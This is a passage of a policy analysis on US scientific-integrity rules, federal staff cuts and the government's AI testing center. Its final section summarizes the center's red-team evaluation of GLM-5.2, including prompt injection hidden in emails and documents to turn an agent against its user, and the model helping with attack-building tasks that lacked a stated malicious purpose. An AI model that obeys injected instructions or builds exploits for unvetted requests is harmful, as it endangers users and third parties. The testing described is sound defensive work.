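The administration argues that the government had earned some of the public's distrust. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to rebuild public trust in science, and the order describes several failures.

One of the order's examples is the school reopening guidance that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in February 2021. The agency had accepted edits from a teachers' union, and the order blames the guidance for keeping many schools partly closed when children were unlikely to become seriously ill. This is a reasonable example of outside influence on scientific advice. But the guidance came out about two weeks after Biden signed his memorandum, before agencies had rewritten their policies, so it is weak evidence about how well those policies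 worked.

In another example, the National Marine Fisheries Service based an opinion on a worst-case projection of the right whale population that the agency itself thought was "very likely" wrong. The order claims that the agency's plans could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery. A federal appeals court overturned the opinion, which shows that the agency had made a serious mistake but also that existing law could correct it.

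The order also criticizes agencies for using a climate scenario called RCP 8.5, which assumes the world will burn more coal by 2100 than, by some estimates, can be recovered. Climate scientists have themselves warned against presenting this scenario as the likely outcome, although it can be useful for studying extreme warming.

Supporters of the order put more weight on reproducibility. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, called it a "sea-change in national policy" in CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. Poor reproducibility is a real problem in at least some fields. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported the results of repeating 100 published experiments. While 97% of the original studies had found statistically significant effects, only 36% of the repeats did. AI evaluation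 is a young field with few settled methods, so it could have similar problems.

The claim about public trust is weaker. The order cites a significant fall in confidence in scientists over five years, but FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, notes that confidence had begun to recover after falling during the pandemic. It is also unclear whether giving appointees more control would restore trust. It might reassure people who think scientists are politically biased, but would probably make those who distrust the president trust the findings less.

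OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, has defended this control by arguing that taxpayers fund the research, so officials appointed to represent the people should help direct it in the national interest. This is a good argument for letting appointees decide what to study and what to do about the results. It is a weaker argument for letting them decide what a study found, since a president learns nothing about a model's hacking ability by winning an election. But summarizing an uncertain result takes judgment, and career scientists can have political biases too.

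### The critics' case

PEER, a group that supports environmental workers in government, objects that the guidance puts no limits on political suppression and gives scientists no way to appeal an appointee's decision. Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (2026) that the order and the actions that followed have weakened integrity protections across the government.

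David Michaels, who ran the Occupational Safety and Health Administration under President Obama, and the law professor Wendy Wagner have both written about how companies exaggerate scientific doubt to avoid regulation. They criticized the order on similar grounds. Every study has some uncertainty or some data that researchers can't release, so an appointee who demands perfection can reject almost any inconvenient finding.

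In Trump's first term, the EPA wrote a rule that gave less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public. Many studies of air pollution rely on confidential medical records, so the rule would have weakened the evidence for pollution limits. A court struck it down in early 2021.

The Union of Concerned Scientists sees the same approach in the EPA's treatment of ethylene oxide, a toxic gas used to sterilize medical equipment. In March 2026 the EPA proposed weakening its limits on the gas "to ensure consistency with the law and gold standard science". The group's *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* says the agency called the evidence of the gas's high toxicity outdated and implied that newer studies discredited the basis for the Biden administration's rules. Regulators should update rules when better studies appear, but the group complains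 that the administration chooses which science to accept by its conclusions. Checking this would require comparing the old and new studies on ethylene oxide in detail.

Critics also accuse the administration of ignoring the order's own principles. Maryam Zaringhalam of the Center for Open Science, who worked at OSTP under Biden, noted that the Energy Department did not put a report playing down the harm from greenhouse gases through regular peer review.

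### What agencies did with the order

Most agencies promised less change than the order's language suggested. *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts* (Daniel, 2025), written for the American Institute of Physics, examined plans from agencies including NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The plans largely continued or expanded what the agencies already did. Zaringhalam took this as evidence that sweeping reform was unnecessary. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the National Science Foundation's statement that scientific culture would have to change.

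Some plans might give scientists more freedom. NIH was considering whether to stop approving the scientific content of its researchers' papers and check only that the papers complied with policy. But 484 of its staff had signed a letter accusing the administration of applying academic freedom selectively and describing the interruption of grants on COVID and health disparities as censorship.

Other agencies made larger changes. The Interior Department said in *Interior Department Restores Gold Standard Science Across Federal Decision-Making* (2025) that it had reinstated its 2018 open science policy. Within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) returned to its January 2021 integrity policy. NOAA also planned to judge violations only through a process led by a senior appointee.

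NOAA's old integrity policy had already led to a finding against the agency's acting head, but the finding had little practical effect. In September 2019 government forecasters in Alabama contradicted President Trump, who had warned that Hurricane Dorian could hit the state. NOAA then issued an unsigned statement criticizing the forecasters. An outside panel found in 2020 that the acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the policy, but he kept the job, and the Senate confirmed him to lead NOAA in 2025.

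The return to the rules of January 2021 brought back NIST's *Scientific Integrity* (2019). This policy also treats the "distortion, alteration, concealment, censorship, or suppression" of valid research by NIST managers or scientists as a violation, so the order did not allow NIST managers to suppress findings. The losses were mostly procedural, since the 2019 text names no integrity officer and does not explicitly cover political appointees.

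In its August 2025 plan, NIST promised new training and measures of compliance, such as the percentage of papers published with full data. On its public web page, updated that month, NIST still called for science free from political allegiances not essential to it. But the page's definition of scientific integrity lacked the 2024 policy's reference to protection from inappropriate influence.

The Commerce Department expected to finish its new policy by the end of 2025, but the policy did not take effect until August 19, 2026. The department also lists a separate order on Gold Standard Science with the same date. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) covers political appointees and sets deadlines for handling complaints. It defines scientific integrity as honesty, objectivity, transparency and good professional practice, and bans both violations of it and research misconduct.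 It does not mention political interference or give scientists an explicit right to speak to the press, although it leaves a 2008 order on public communications in place.

Two weeks earlier, the Energy Department had written stronger protections under the same executive order. Its *Scientific Integrity* (2026) forbids staff to suppress or alter findings, or to pressure others into doing so. It also bars them from using classification to suppress scientific results, which would be a valuable protection for tests of AI models. The executive order did not stop the Commerce Department from adopting an explicit ban, so the department's own choice of wording accounts for part of the difference.

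### A disputed test result

Suppose the testing center wants to know whether a new model helps inexperienced people carry out cyberattacks. It asks 160 volunteers to break into a practice network and lets half of them use the model. Of the 80 with the model, 28 (35%) succeed, compared with 16 (20%) of the 80 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 29. The model probably helps, but the effect could be trivial or large.

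The center's scientists write, "The model substantially increases the success of inexperienced attackers." A political appointee at the Commerce Department wants the sentence to read, "The test found no conclusive evidence that the model helps attackers."

Both sentences are flawed. The scientists' "substantially" is too strong, because the true effect might be tiny. The appointee's version leaves out the 15-point estimate and the interval, which starts just above zero. A fair sentence would give the estimate and the interval, and both sets of rules would support it.

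Under NIST's 2024 policy, the appointee could point out that the draft left out the margin of error, and the scientists would have a good reason to add it. But asking them to write "no conclusive evidence" would probably break the policy, because it would make the finding less accurate. The scientists could complain to NIST's integrity officer. They could also explain the result to a reporter, unless it was classified. A complaint might still fail, because NIST's policy had limited force over an official elsewhere in the department.

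Under the current rules, the appointee can make a formal case against the scientists, because the executive order requires employees to communicate uncertainty and the draft didn't. The senior appointee in charge of the process could find a violation and have the published sentence corrected. A correction that only added the interval would improve the report. If the correction instead replaced the finding with "no conclusive evidence", it would violate the order's requirement that communication match the analysis, but the official who made that mistake would also control the complaint process.

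The scientists could accuse the first appointee of violating scientific integrity. Commerce lets agencies such as NIST use their own complaint procedures if they are consistent with the executive order. Where an agency has no procedure, the department's integrity officer, who reports to the deputy secretary, has 14 days to decide whether to investigate. A committee of five department employees, including three subject experts, then has 120 days to investigate and 30 more to report. The officer makes the final decision within another seven days. As a safeguard, the case goes to the department's inspector general instead if the accused works directly under the secretary's or deputy secretary's office.

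| | NIST policy of 2024 | Executive order and Commerce policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may change the finding | The scientists, after technical review; officials may not ask for a less accurate version | The scientists, but a process run by a senior appointee can correct it |
| Who hears the scientists' complaint | NIST's integrity officer, with outside referral if the director's office is involved | NIST or the department, under a senior appointee; the inspector general in some cases |
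| What the agency publishes | The finding and, where practical, the data and methods behind it | The finding, its uncertainty and the data and code, unless an exception applies |
| Public count of complaints | Required every year | Not required by the department's policy |

The department's deadlines add up to 171 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos, so the disputed model might no longer be on sale by the end of an investigation. A scientist who won would have corrected the record too late to affect the decision.

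Discipline could also discourage scientists from complaining. Penalties under the Commerce policy range from a warning to dismissal. The policy excludes honest mistakes and differences of opinion from research misconduct, employees can contest a punishment, and whistleblower law still protects them. But a scientist who expects an appointee to judge the case may choose vaguer wording from the start, and nobody outside the agency would know.

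Cyberattacks are a matter of national security, and the executive order applies to national security functions only as far as the agency head decides it should. The commerce secretary might therefore exempt the test from the order's rules on data and uncertainty. The department's own integrity policy has no such general exception, so its ban on falsification would still apply. But none of these rules guarantees that the public will see the result. Reports in June 2026 that the center had been told to stop publishing suggest that whether results are published may matter more than how the rules are worded.

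An administration in a dispute with an AI developer might also want a report to exaggerate the danger of the developer's model. The same protections would then help the developer. Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, a developer can also formally ask an agency to correct a published finding about its model.

### Reproducing tests of closed models

Independent researchers would struggle to reproduce the test in this example even if everyone involved behaved perfectly. The developers of most leading American models do not release the weights, so outsiders can use a model only through the company's service. The company can change or withdraw the model at any time.

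Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 to block the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. A scientist who tried to repeat their experiment in July would almost certainly have failed, even though the original finding was correct. Under OSTP's definition, that failure could look like evidence against the finding.

Government testers may also have a different version of a model from the one the public uses, perhaps one with fewer safeguards. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and its performance depends on what software it can use and how long it may work. A second team that got a different result would have to work out whether the first team had made a mistake or had tested something else.

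Open data is also a problem because if the center published its hacking tasks and the model's successful answers, developers could train future models on them, and the test would stop measuring ability. The answers might also help real attackers, and developers could object that the records reveal trade secrets. The executive order allows agencies to withhold information for security or business reasons, but a test that relied on these exceptions would still fall short of the ideal of open data, and opponents of a rule could cite that against it.

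NIST anticipated part of this difficulty, warning in its plan that some of the nine principles may not apply to all of its work and that compliance may be hard to measure. For comparison, NOAA proposed in the same document to record methods and assumptions carefully, use peer review and discuss uncertainty openly, because researchers cannot repeat a hurricane on demand.

The testing center could do something similar for AI. A developer could agree to keep a frozen copy of each tested model for a few years, so that a second team of government or outside testers with security clearance could rerun the test. The center could publish its methods and margins of error, keep the most dangerous tasks secret, and release old tasks once it had replaced them. This would cost money and need the developers' cooperation, which no law currently requires.

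Models with downloadable weights are much easier to study, because anyone can keep an exact copy. A strict demand for reproducibility could therefore leave the government with better evidence about these models, many of them Chinese, than about the most capable American ones, which a testing law would mainly concern.

Despite these difficulties, the principles could improve both government findings that an AI model is dangerous and developers' claims that a model is safe. The developers' claims are at least as hard to reproduce. The order also treats negative results as useful, and agencies would give companies and the public a more accurate picture of AI's dangers if they also published tests in which they found none. The risk is that officials will apply the principles strictly only to findings they dislike.

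### The Scientific Integrity Act

Biden's memorandum lasted about four years, and another president could revoke the Gold Standard Science order just as easily. The Scientific Integrity Act would put the basic protections into a statute. Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, has introduced versions of it repeatedly, most recently in 2025, but Congress has never enacted it.

The bill would forbid federal employees from suppressing or distorting scientific findings. Agencies that fund, conduct or oversee research would have to adopt integrity policies, appoint integrity officers and create procedures for complaints. NIST is one of these agencies, so the bill would cover its tests of AI models. In 2019 the House science committee approved a version by 25 votes to 6. Its sponsors had removed a provision that would have let scientists speak to reporters without prior approval, in order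 to win Republican support.

A statute would have advantages over a presidential order, because the president could not revoke it alone and an official who altered a scientific finding would be breaking a law instead of an internal policy. But the executive branch would still investigate most complaints, and the case of Neil Jacobs suggests that a finding of misconduct achieves little if nobody acts on it. The courts might also resist strict limits on appointees' control, since the Supreme Court has increasingly favored the president's authority over executive officials.

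Tonko would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Like an AI law, it would need Republican votes in the Senate and could face a veto from the president, who signed the current rules. Putting narrower protections into an AI bill might be easier. For example, Congress could require the testing center to publish a summary of each evaluation, with its margin of error and any written objections from the scientists who did the work.

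## Loss of staff and outside advisers

Scientific integrity rules can protect an agency's findings only if the agency still has people who can produce them. Since January 2025, the federal government has lost staff in nearly every field and dismissed many of its outside advisers.

### How many people left

The federal government employed 2,313,216 people in September 2024. The count it published in January 2026 was 2,084,618, a fall of 9.9%. The lower number is probably for November 2025, because CBPP's *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* uses the same release and measures a fall of nearly 10% to that month. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* dates the number to January 2026.

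The losses continued. Between President Trump's inauguration and September 2026, 258,108 more people left the government than joined it, according to *Workforce Changes*, a page run by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. Deferred resignation, an offer of several months' full pay in return for quitting, was accepted by 141,084 employees. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 employees left in 2025 and about 127,000 arrived. The hiring freeze that began on Trump's first day made exceptions for immigration, national security and public safety, so many of the new arrivals probably do different work from the people who left.

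The nonprofit Partnership for Public Service calculates that federal science agencies lost 117,840 employees between September 2024 and February 2026. That was 14% of their staff, compared with 12.3% for the whole government, according to Government Executive's *Weakening career staff while boosting political appointees at science agencies*.

Many of these people were not scientists. *The Unraveling of Public Science*, an earlier edition of the count by the Partnership for Public Service, classes veterans' hospitals, national parks and the Federal Emergency Management Agency as science agencies. Its percentages imply that about three-fifths of the staff it covers worked in health, a category that includes the veterans' hospitals and the military's medical commands.

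Doctorates are a closer measure of scientific expertise. The Partnership cites an analysis in Science that found 10,109 employees with PhDs in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. OPM classified most of these departures as voluntary, though some people probably took a buyout because they expected to lose their jobs anyway.

NIST, which houses the AI testing center, shrank by 17%. More than 700 people left in 2025, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). Only about 80 of them took deferred resignation, and the official data show no completed layoffs, so most must have left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or dismissal during probation. NIST replaced few of them. At the science agencies Zhang examined, new hires in 2025 were at most 2% of the workforce.

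The Partnership gives a larger loss, 23.4%, for the group of agencies that includes NIST, but that group also includes NASA. NASA's recorded losses rose from 12% to 24% when OPM added the January 2026 data, almost entirely because of deferred resignations.

NIST has bought some outside help, more than doubling its commitments for research contracts between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. But as with the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act, the agency still needs its own experts to judge the contractors' work. Lost teams are also slow to rebuild. After NIST dismissed its Atomic Spectroscopy Group, whose measurements are used in making microchips, NASA took the team on as contractors. The Partnership, citing the New York Times, expects the group's experiments to take more than a year and a half to restart.

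### What happened to the AI specialists

These totals don't show how much AI expertise the government lost. Federal AI specialists work under titles such as computer scientist, data scientist and engineer, so the personnel data don't count them separately. Losing twenty people who know how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons would matter more to an AI rule than losing several thousand park rangers, but it would not change any of the percentages above.

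In October 2023, President Biden ordered a drive to hire AI specialists, and by July 2024 agencies had hired more than 200, according to the Biden White House. Many of them would still have been on probation in early 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed probationary employees across the government. New staff are easier to fire, so the government risked losing the skills it had acquired most recently. Angelica Quirarte, a former official who helped recruit about 250 AI specialists, estimated in 2025 that only about a tenth were still in government, according to Time magazine. This is one person's estimate, but even if three times as many had stayed, the government would have lost most of them within a year.

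A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the mass dismissals were unlawful, and an appeals court heard the government's appeal in August 2026, according to the American Federation of Government Employees, a union that brought the case. Zhang notes that the ruling did not require agencies to reinstate many of the people they had fired. An AI engineer who had since found a better-paid job would have had little reason to return anyway.

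The administration has since started hiring technologists again. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, a plan to bring in about 1,000 of them, mostly for two-year terms. Short terms are useful in AI because someone who recently left a leading company knows things that a civil servant of ten years may not. They are less suited to rulemaking, since a person hired to work on a rule could leave before the agency has to defend it in court.

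CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helped design the unpublished testing framework, is also rebuilding. Its acting director planned to fill 329 "mission-critical" jobs and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of June 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*. The Homeland Security secretary testified that the agency needed about 600 more people. Nextgov/FCW also describes low morale in the White House cyber office, which asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. People who spoke to the outlet attributed the low morale partly to doubts about the office's handling of AI.

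The rehiring suggests that part of the shortage was the administration's choice and that it can correct that part. But this takes time, and applicants may be warier than before. In 2025 OPM began asking them to write an essay on how they would advance one of Trump's executive orders. In September 2026 a judge blocked the question, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment, and OPM replaced it.

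### Career staff without job protection

The administration has also made it easier to dismiss some of the career staff who remain. OPM's rule *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) put into effect Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for career officials who influence policy. Agencies must still hire them on merit but can dismiss them without the usual procedures.

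The rule took effect on March 9, 2026, and Trump moved the first jobs into the category on June 3. The move affected about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, far fewer than the 50,000 employees OPM had originally expected (Bednar 2026, *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*). About 97% of the positions are at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, is among the five departments with the most affected positions.

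These officials can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears such cases. If they face retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, they must complain to their own agency's lawyers instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel (Defense One, 2026).

Most people who test AI models probably keep their protections, because the list consists mainly of senior managers, though it includes some scientists, such as epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The officials who would turn a test result into a rule are more exposed. The list includes 137 positions at the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 employees and contains the office that reviews rules. The administration's guidance also treats "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with proposed regulations" as work that can qualify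 a job for the category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). A later order could therefore cover nearly anyone who drafts an AI rule. White House officials said Trump had no imminent plans to add more workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges*.

#### The argument from accountability

The administration mainly argues that an election has less effect than it should if unelected officials can obstruct the president's program and keep their jobs. Kratsios defends appointees' control over science on similar democratic grounds. OPM adds that the founders of the merit system did not think it required protection from dismissal. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive examinations to stop politicians from giving jobs to their supporters, but it let agencies dismiss people for almost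 any nonpolitical reason. No civil servants could appeal to a body outside their agency until Congress gave veterans that right in the 1940s.

In the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Trump also made a practical argument, citing surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. This is a weakness in the civil service, and an AI testing program would suffer if its manager was incompetent and nobody could replace him. But fixing this weakness does not require removing outside appeals altogether, since Congress could make dismissal quicker and keep a short appeal.

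Of the comments OPM received on its proposal, 94% opposed it, but people who comment on a rule tend to feel strongly about it, so the figure is weak evidence of public opinion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Everything You Need to Know (and Ask!) About OPM's New Schedule Policy/Career* raises the concern most relevant to AI, that the change could put political pressure on specialized technical staff. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie 2026) reports OPM's response that the rule forbids patronage, loyalty tests and political discrimination. However, the agency accused of breaking the ban would also handle the complaint, which weakens OPM's response.

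#### The legal dispute

Several unions and public interest groups have sued, and the dispute is still in the courts. Judges paused some of the cases until Trump named the jobs, so agencies began moving people before any judge had decided whether the category was lawful.

The main question is what Congress meant when it exempted positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from the usual protections. In Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), the challengers argue that Congress meant only political appointees. OPM replies that the exemption depends on the character of the position, and that Congress kept the exemption in 1990 when it gave more employees the right to appeal. The challengers also argue that the government must give employees a hearing before taking away job protection they have already earned. Bednar finds these arguments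 serious but expects the Supreme Court to be less receptive than the lower courts.

The administration has also dismissed some protected employees outside the category by claiming that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, overrides the civil service laws. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, rejected that claim, according to the reporter Erich Wagner (2026) in *Judge*. In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the administration eventually wins on Article II, it will have little need for Schedule Policy/Career, because the president could dismiss many other officials as well.

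### Why officials acquire expertise

Job protection may affect how much officials bother to learn. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty modeled this in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). In their model, expertise takes effort to acquire and is useful only inside the government. Officials are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who don't. Legislators can encourage expertise by giving officials discretion over policy, but this appeals only to zealots, and only if they expect to stay long enough to use it.

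Suppose a Commerce Department official is deciding whether to spend a year learning how to evaluate frontier models. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the effort counts as a loss of 10 points. In each of the following four years, the official gains 6 points if they still have the job and their superiors follow the resulting advice. If *p* is the chance of keeping the job each year and *q* is the chance that superiors follow the advice, the expected benefit is 6*q*(*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴).

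| Situation | Chance of keeping the job each year | Chance that superiors follow the advice | Expected benefit | Worth the cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job, some influence | 95% | 60% | 12.7 | Yes |
| Insecure job, same influence | 70% | 60% | 6.4 | No |
| Secure job, less influence | 95% | 40% | 8.5 | No |

With a 60% chance of influence, the training is worthwhile only if the official expects at least an 86% chance of keeping the job each year. An administration can therefore discourage expertise without firing anyone, either by making people fear dismissal or by ignoring what they tell it. The effect would also be hard to notice, because the staff figures would still include the official.

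AI differs from the model because companies pay very well for people who can evaluate AI systems. An official who expects to be fired might still learn the subject to get a better job afterwards. Job insecurity may therefore do less to stop officials from learning about AI and more to make them leave once they have learned. The model applies better to skills that only a government needs, such as turning a test result into a rule that will hold up in court.

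The model also supports part of the administration's case. If only people with strong views on policy make the effort to become experts, an expert civil service will be full of people with strong views, and some will disagree with the president. Gailmard and Patty conclude that this system does not produce experts who have no preferences of their own. An elected government therefore has to accept some disagreement from its experts or make do with less expertise.

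### Evidence from earlier administrations

David Lewis compared federal programs run by political appointees with those run by career officials in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007). He used scores from George W. Bush's budget office, which graded hundreds of programs from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. Programs under appointees scored several points lower on average, even after Lewis allowed for other differences between the programs. Appointees had more education and more varied careers, but neither was associated with better scores. Career managers had worked longer in the agency and stayed longer in the post, both of which were associated with better scores.

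The grades came from a president's own budget office, which had no obvious reason to mark down that president's appointees. But Lewis could not assign managers to programs at random, and presidents may send appointees to programs that are already in trouble or hard to run, which would make appointees look worse than they are. The study also measured how well programs were managed, and a well-managed program can still pursue a policy that voters rejected. Its findings are relevant now because, according to the Partnership, the number of appointees has grown in Trump's second term, and some work in agencies that had none in recent years.

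In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and Lewis used personnel records for millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to compare departure rates at different points in presidential terms and in agencies with different political leanings. Senior career officials were more likely to leave at the start of a new presidency, especially in agencies whose views were far from the new president's. Some managers just below them seemed to stay longer in the hope of promotion into the vacancies.

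Some loss of experience in 2025 was therefore to be expected under any new president, but this loss was unusually large. According to Zhang, the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% between 2024 and 2025, compared with 8% over the whole period from 1998 to 2024. Buyouts, mass dismissals and a hiring freeze explain this much better than an ordinary change of president does. The freeze also meant that agencies could not easily refill the jobs, as they normally would.

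A third study gives the administration some support. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found no political cycle in departures from the civil service as a whole, which suggests that the effect Bolton and colleagues found is concentrated among senior staff. They also found that when officials who manage government contracts served under a president of the other party, their cost overruns were about 8% higher than when the same officials served under a president of their own. The researchers think low morale is the most likely reason.

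So officials seem to work somewhat less well for a president they oppose. But 8% is a modest loss, and replacing an experienced official with a loyal beginner could easily cause a larger one. The contracting officials in the study also had job protection. Threatening to dismiss them might have made them more careful or lowered their morale further.

### Outside advisers

Agencies can make up for some missing expertise by consulting outsiders. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 lets them set up advisory panels, but requires each panel to have a fair balance of viewpoints and to hold most of its meetings in public.

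On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and concentrate on national security. One committee, the AI Safety and Security Board, advised on using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, along with academics and civil rights leaders. Another, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks. Later that month, the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the members of its two main scientific panels. The Commerce Department also closed committees that advised on economic statistics.

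The government has about a thousand advisory panels, and some probably deserved to go. A committee that meets twice a year to approve a report nobody reads wastes its members' time. New administrations also tend to suspect that their predecessors chose the advisers for their politics. But the AI board was less than a year old, and the cyber board lost its members in the middle of an investigation, so neither was much like a committee that had outlived its use.

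Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the president on subjects such as competitiveness, research and the workforce. The Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members in 2022, from companies, universities, nonprofits and a labor organization, and NIST provided the committee's staff. In its first main report, in 2023, the committee urged the government to support NIST's AI risk framework. A president cannot abolish the committee by executive order, because it exists by statute, but the Commerce Secretary chooses its members and no law requires anyone to follow their advice.

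The most prominent panel today is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025. In March 2026 he named its first 13 members, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. Nearly all of them run or invest in technology companies. John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the only one known mainly as an academic scientist, and he has also co-founded a company.

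There is a good case for having industry members on the council. They know what the next generation of chips and models will be able to do, often long before anyone in government. They can also say which safety measures a company could adopt in a month and which would take years. President Biden's council also included executives from AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia. The council only gives advice, so the president can ignore anything that looks self-serving.

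Academics made up most of Biden's council of roughly 30, a larger share than on the present council, and they could contradict the executives with some authority. The present council has no member known mainly for research on the risks of AI, although the White House asked it in November 2026 to report on those risks. Nvidia, Meta and Google have signed the accord on self-policing, and Andreessen's firm helps to fund the political group Leading the Future. Several members would benefit if the council concluded that voluntary measures are enough, though that conclusion may well be right.

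An agency that has lost its own experts is less able to check the council's report and correct for the members' interests, so it has to take more of the report on trust. Trump could easily reduce the problem by adding researchers who have no stake in an AI company, since his order allows up to 24 members and there is still room for more.

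## The federal center that tests AI models

Although the government has lost many of its AI specialists, it still has one office whose main job is to find out what advanced models can do. The center is small, but many people think its technical staff is among the best in Washington, according to Transformer. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). If Congress passed a law on frontier models, the center would probably have to supply much of the evidence for the rules.

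### How the center tests a model

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the center's testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on the center's own cloud servers. They then repeated two of the tests Z.ai had reported and reproduced the company's results, so they could be fairly sure they had set the model up properly.

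The evaluators first measured what the model could do. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each milestone it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. In another test, PortBench, the model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

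For comparison, the center ran American models with some of their safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about a model's ability from a refusal. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
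| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On the center's own software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It came much closer to the American models on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test. Developers can train on public tests, so the center's own test is more trustworthy, though it may also just be harder. Either way, a government that relied on Z.ai's description would have overrated the model.

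The center combines the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points ahead would solve about 91% of them. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking it was about level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

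Next, the testers put the model to work in a simulated office and tried to turn it against its user by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks they tried succeeded. They also used a system that kept generating new attacks. The model withstood it longer than other downloadable models did, but not as long as the American models did.

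Finally, the testers asked GLM-5.2 for help with misuse. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten attack-building tasks that came without a malicious explanation. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results understate the danger, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

The testers finished 22 days after GLM-5.2 came out, and CAISI (2026) released the results nine days later. The center can work faster. With its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In that study, models tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17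 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Nobody was defending the network, so Kimi K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

### Advice that companies can ignore

A developer does not have to change a model that the center finds dangerous. The center's access agreements are voluntary, and so are NIST's guidelines. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, points out that such guidelines can become binding when someone else adopts them. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as advice and is now a condition of defense contracts. Agencies could also make tests of AI models a condition of their contracts. But a contract binds only companies that want the government's business, and it might not affect what those companies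 sell to other customers.

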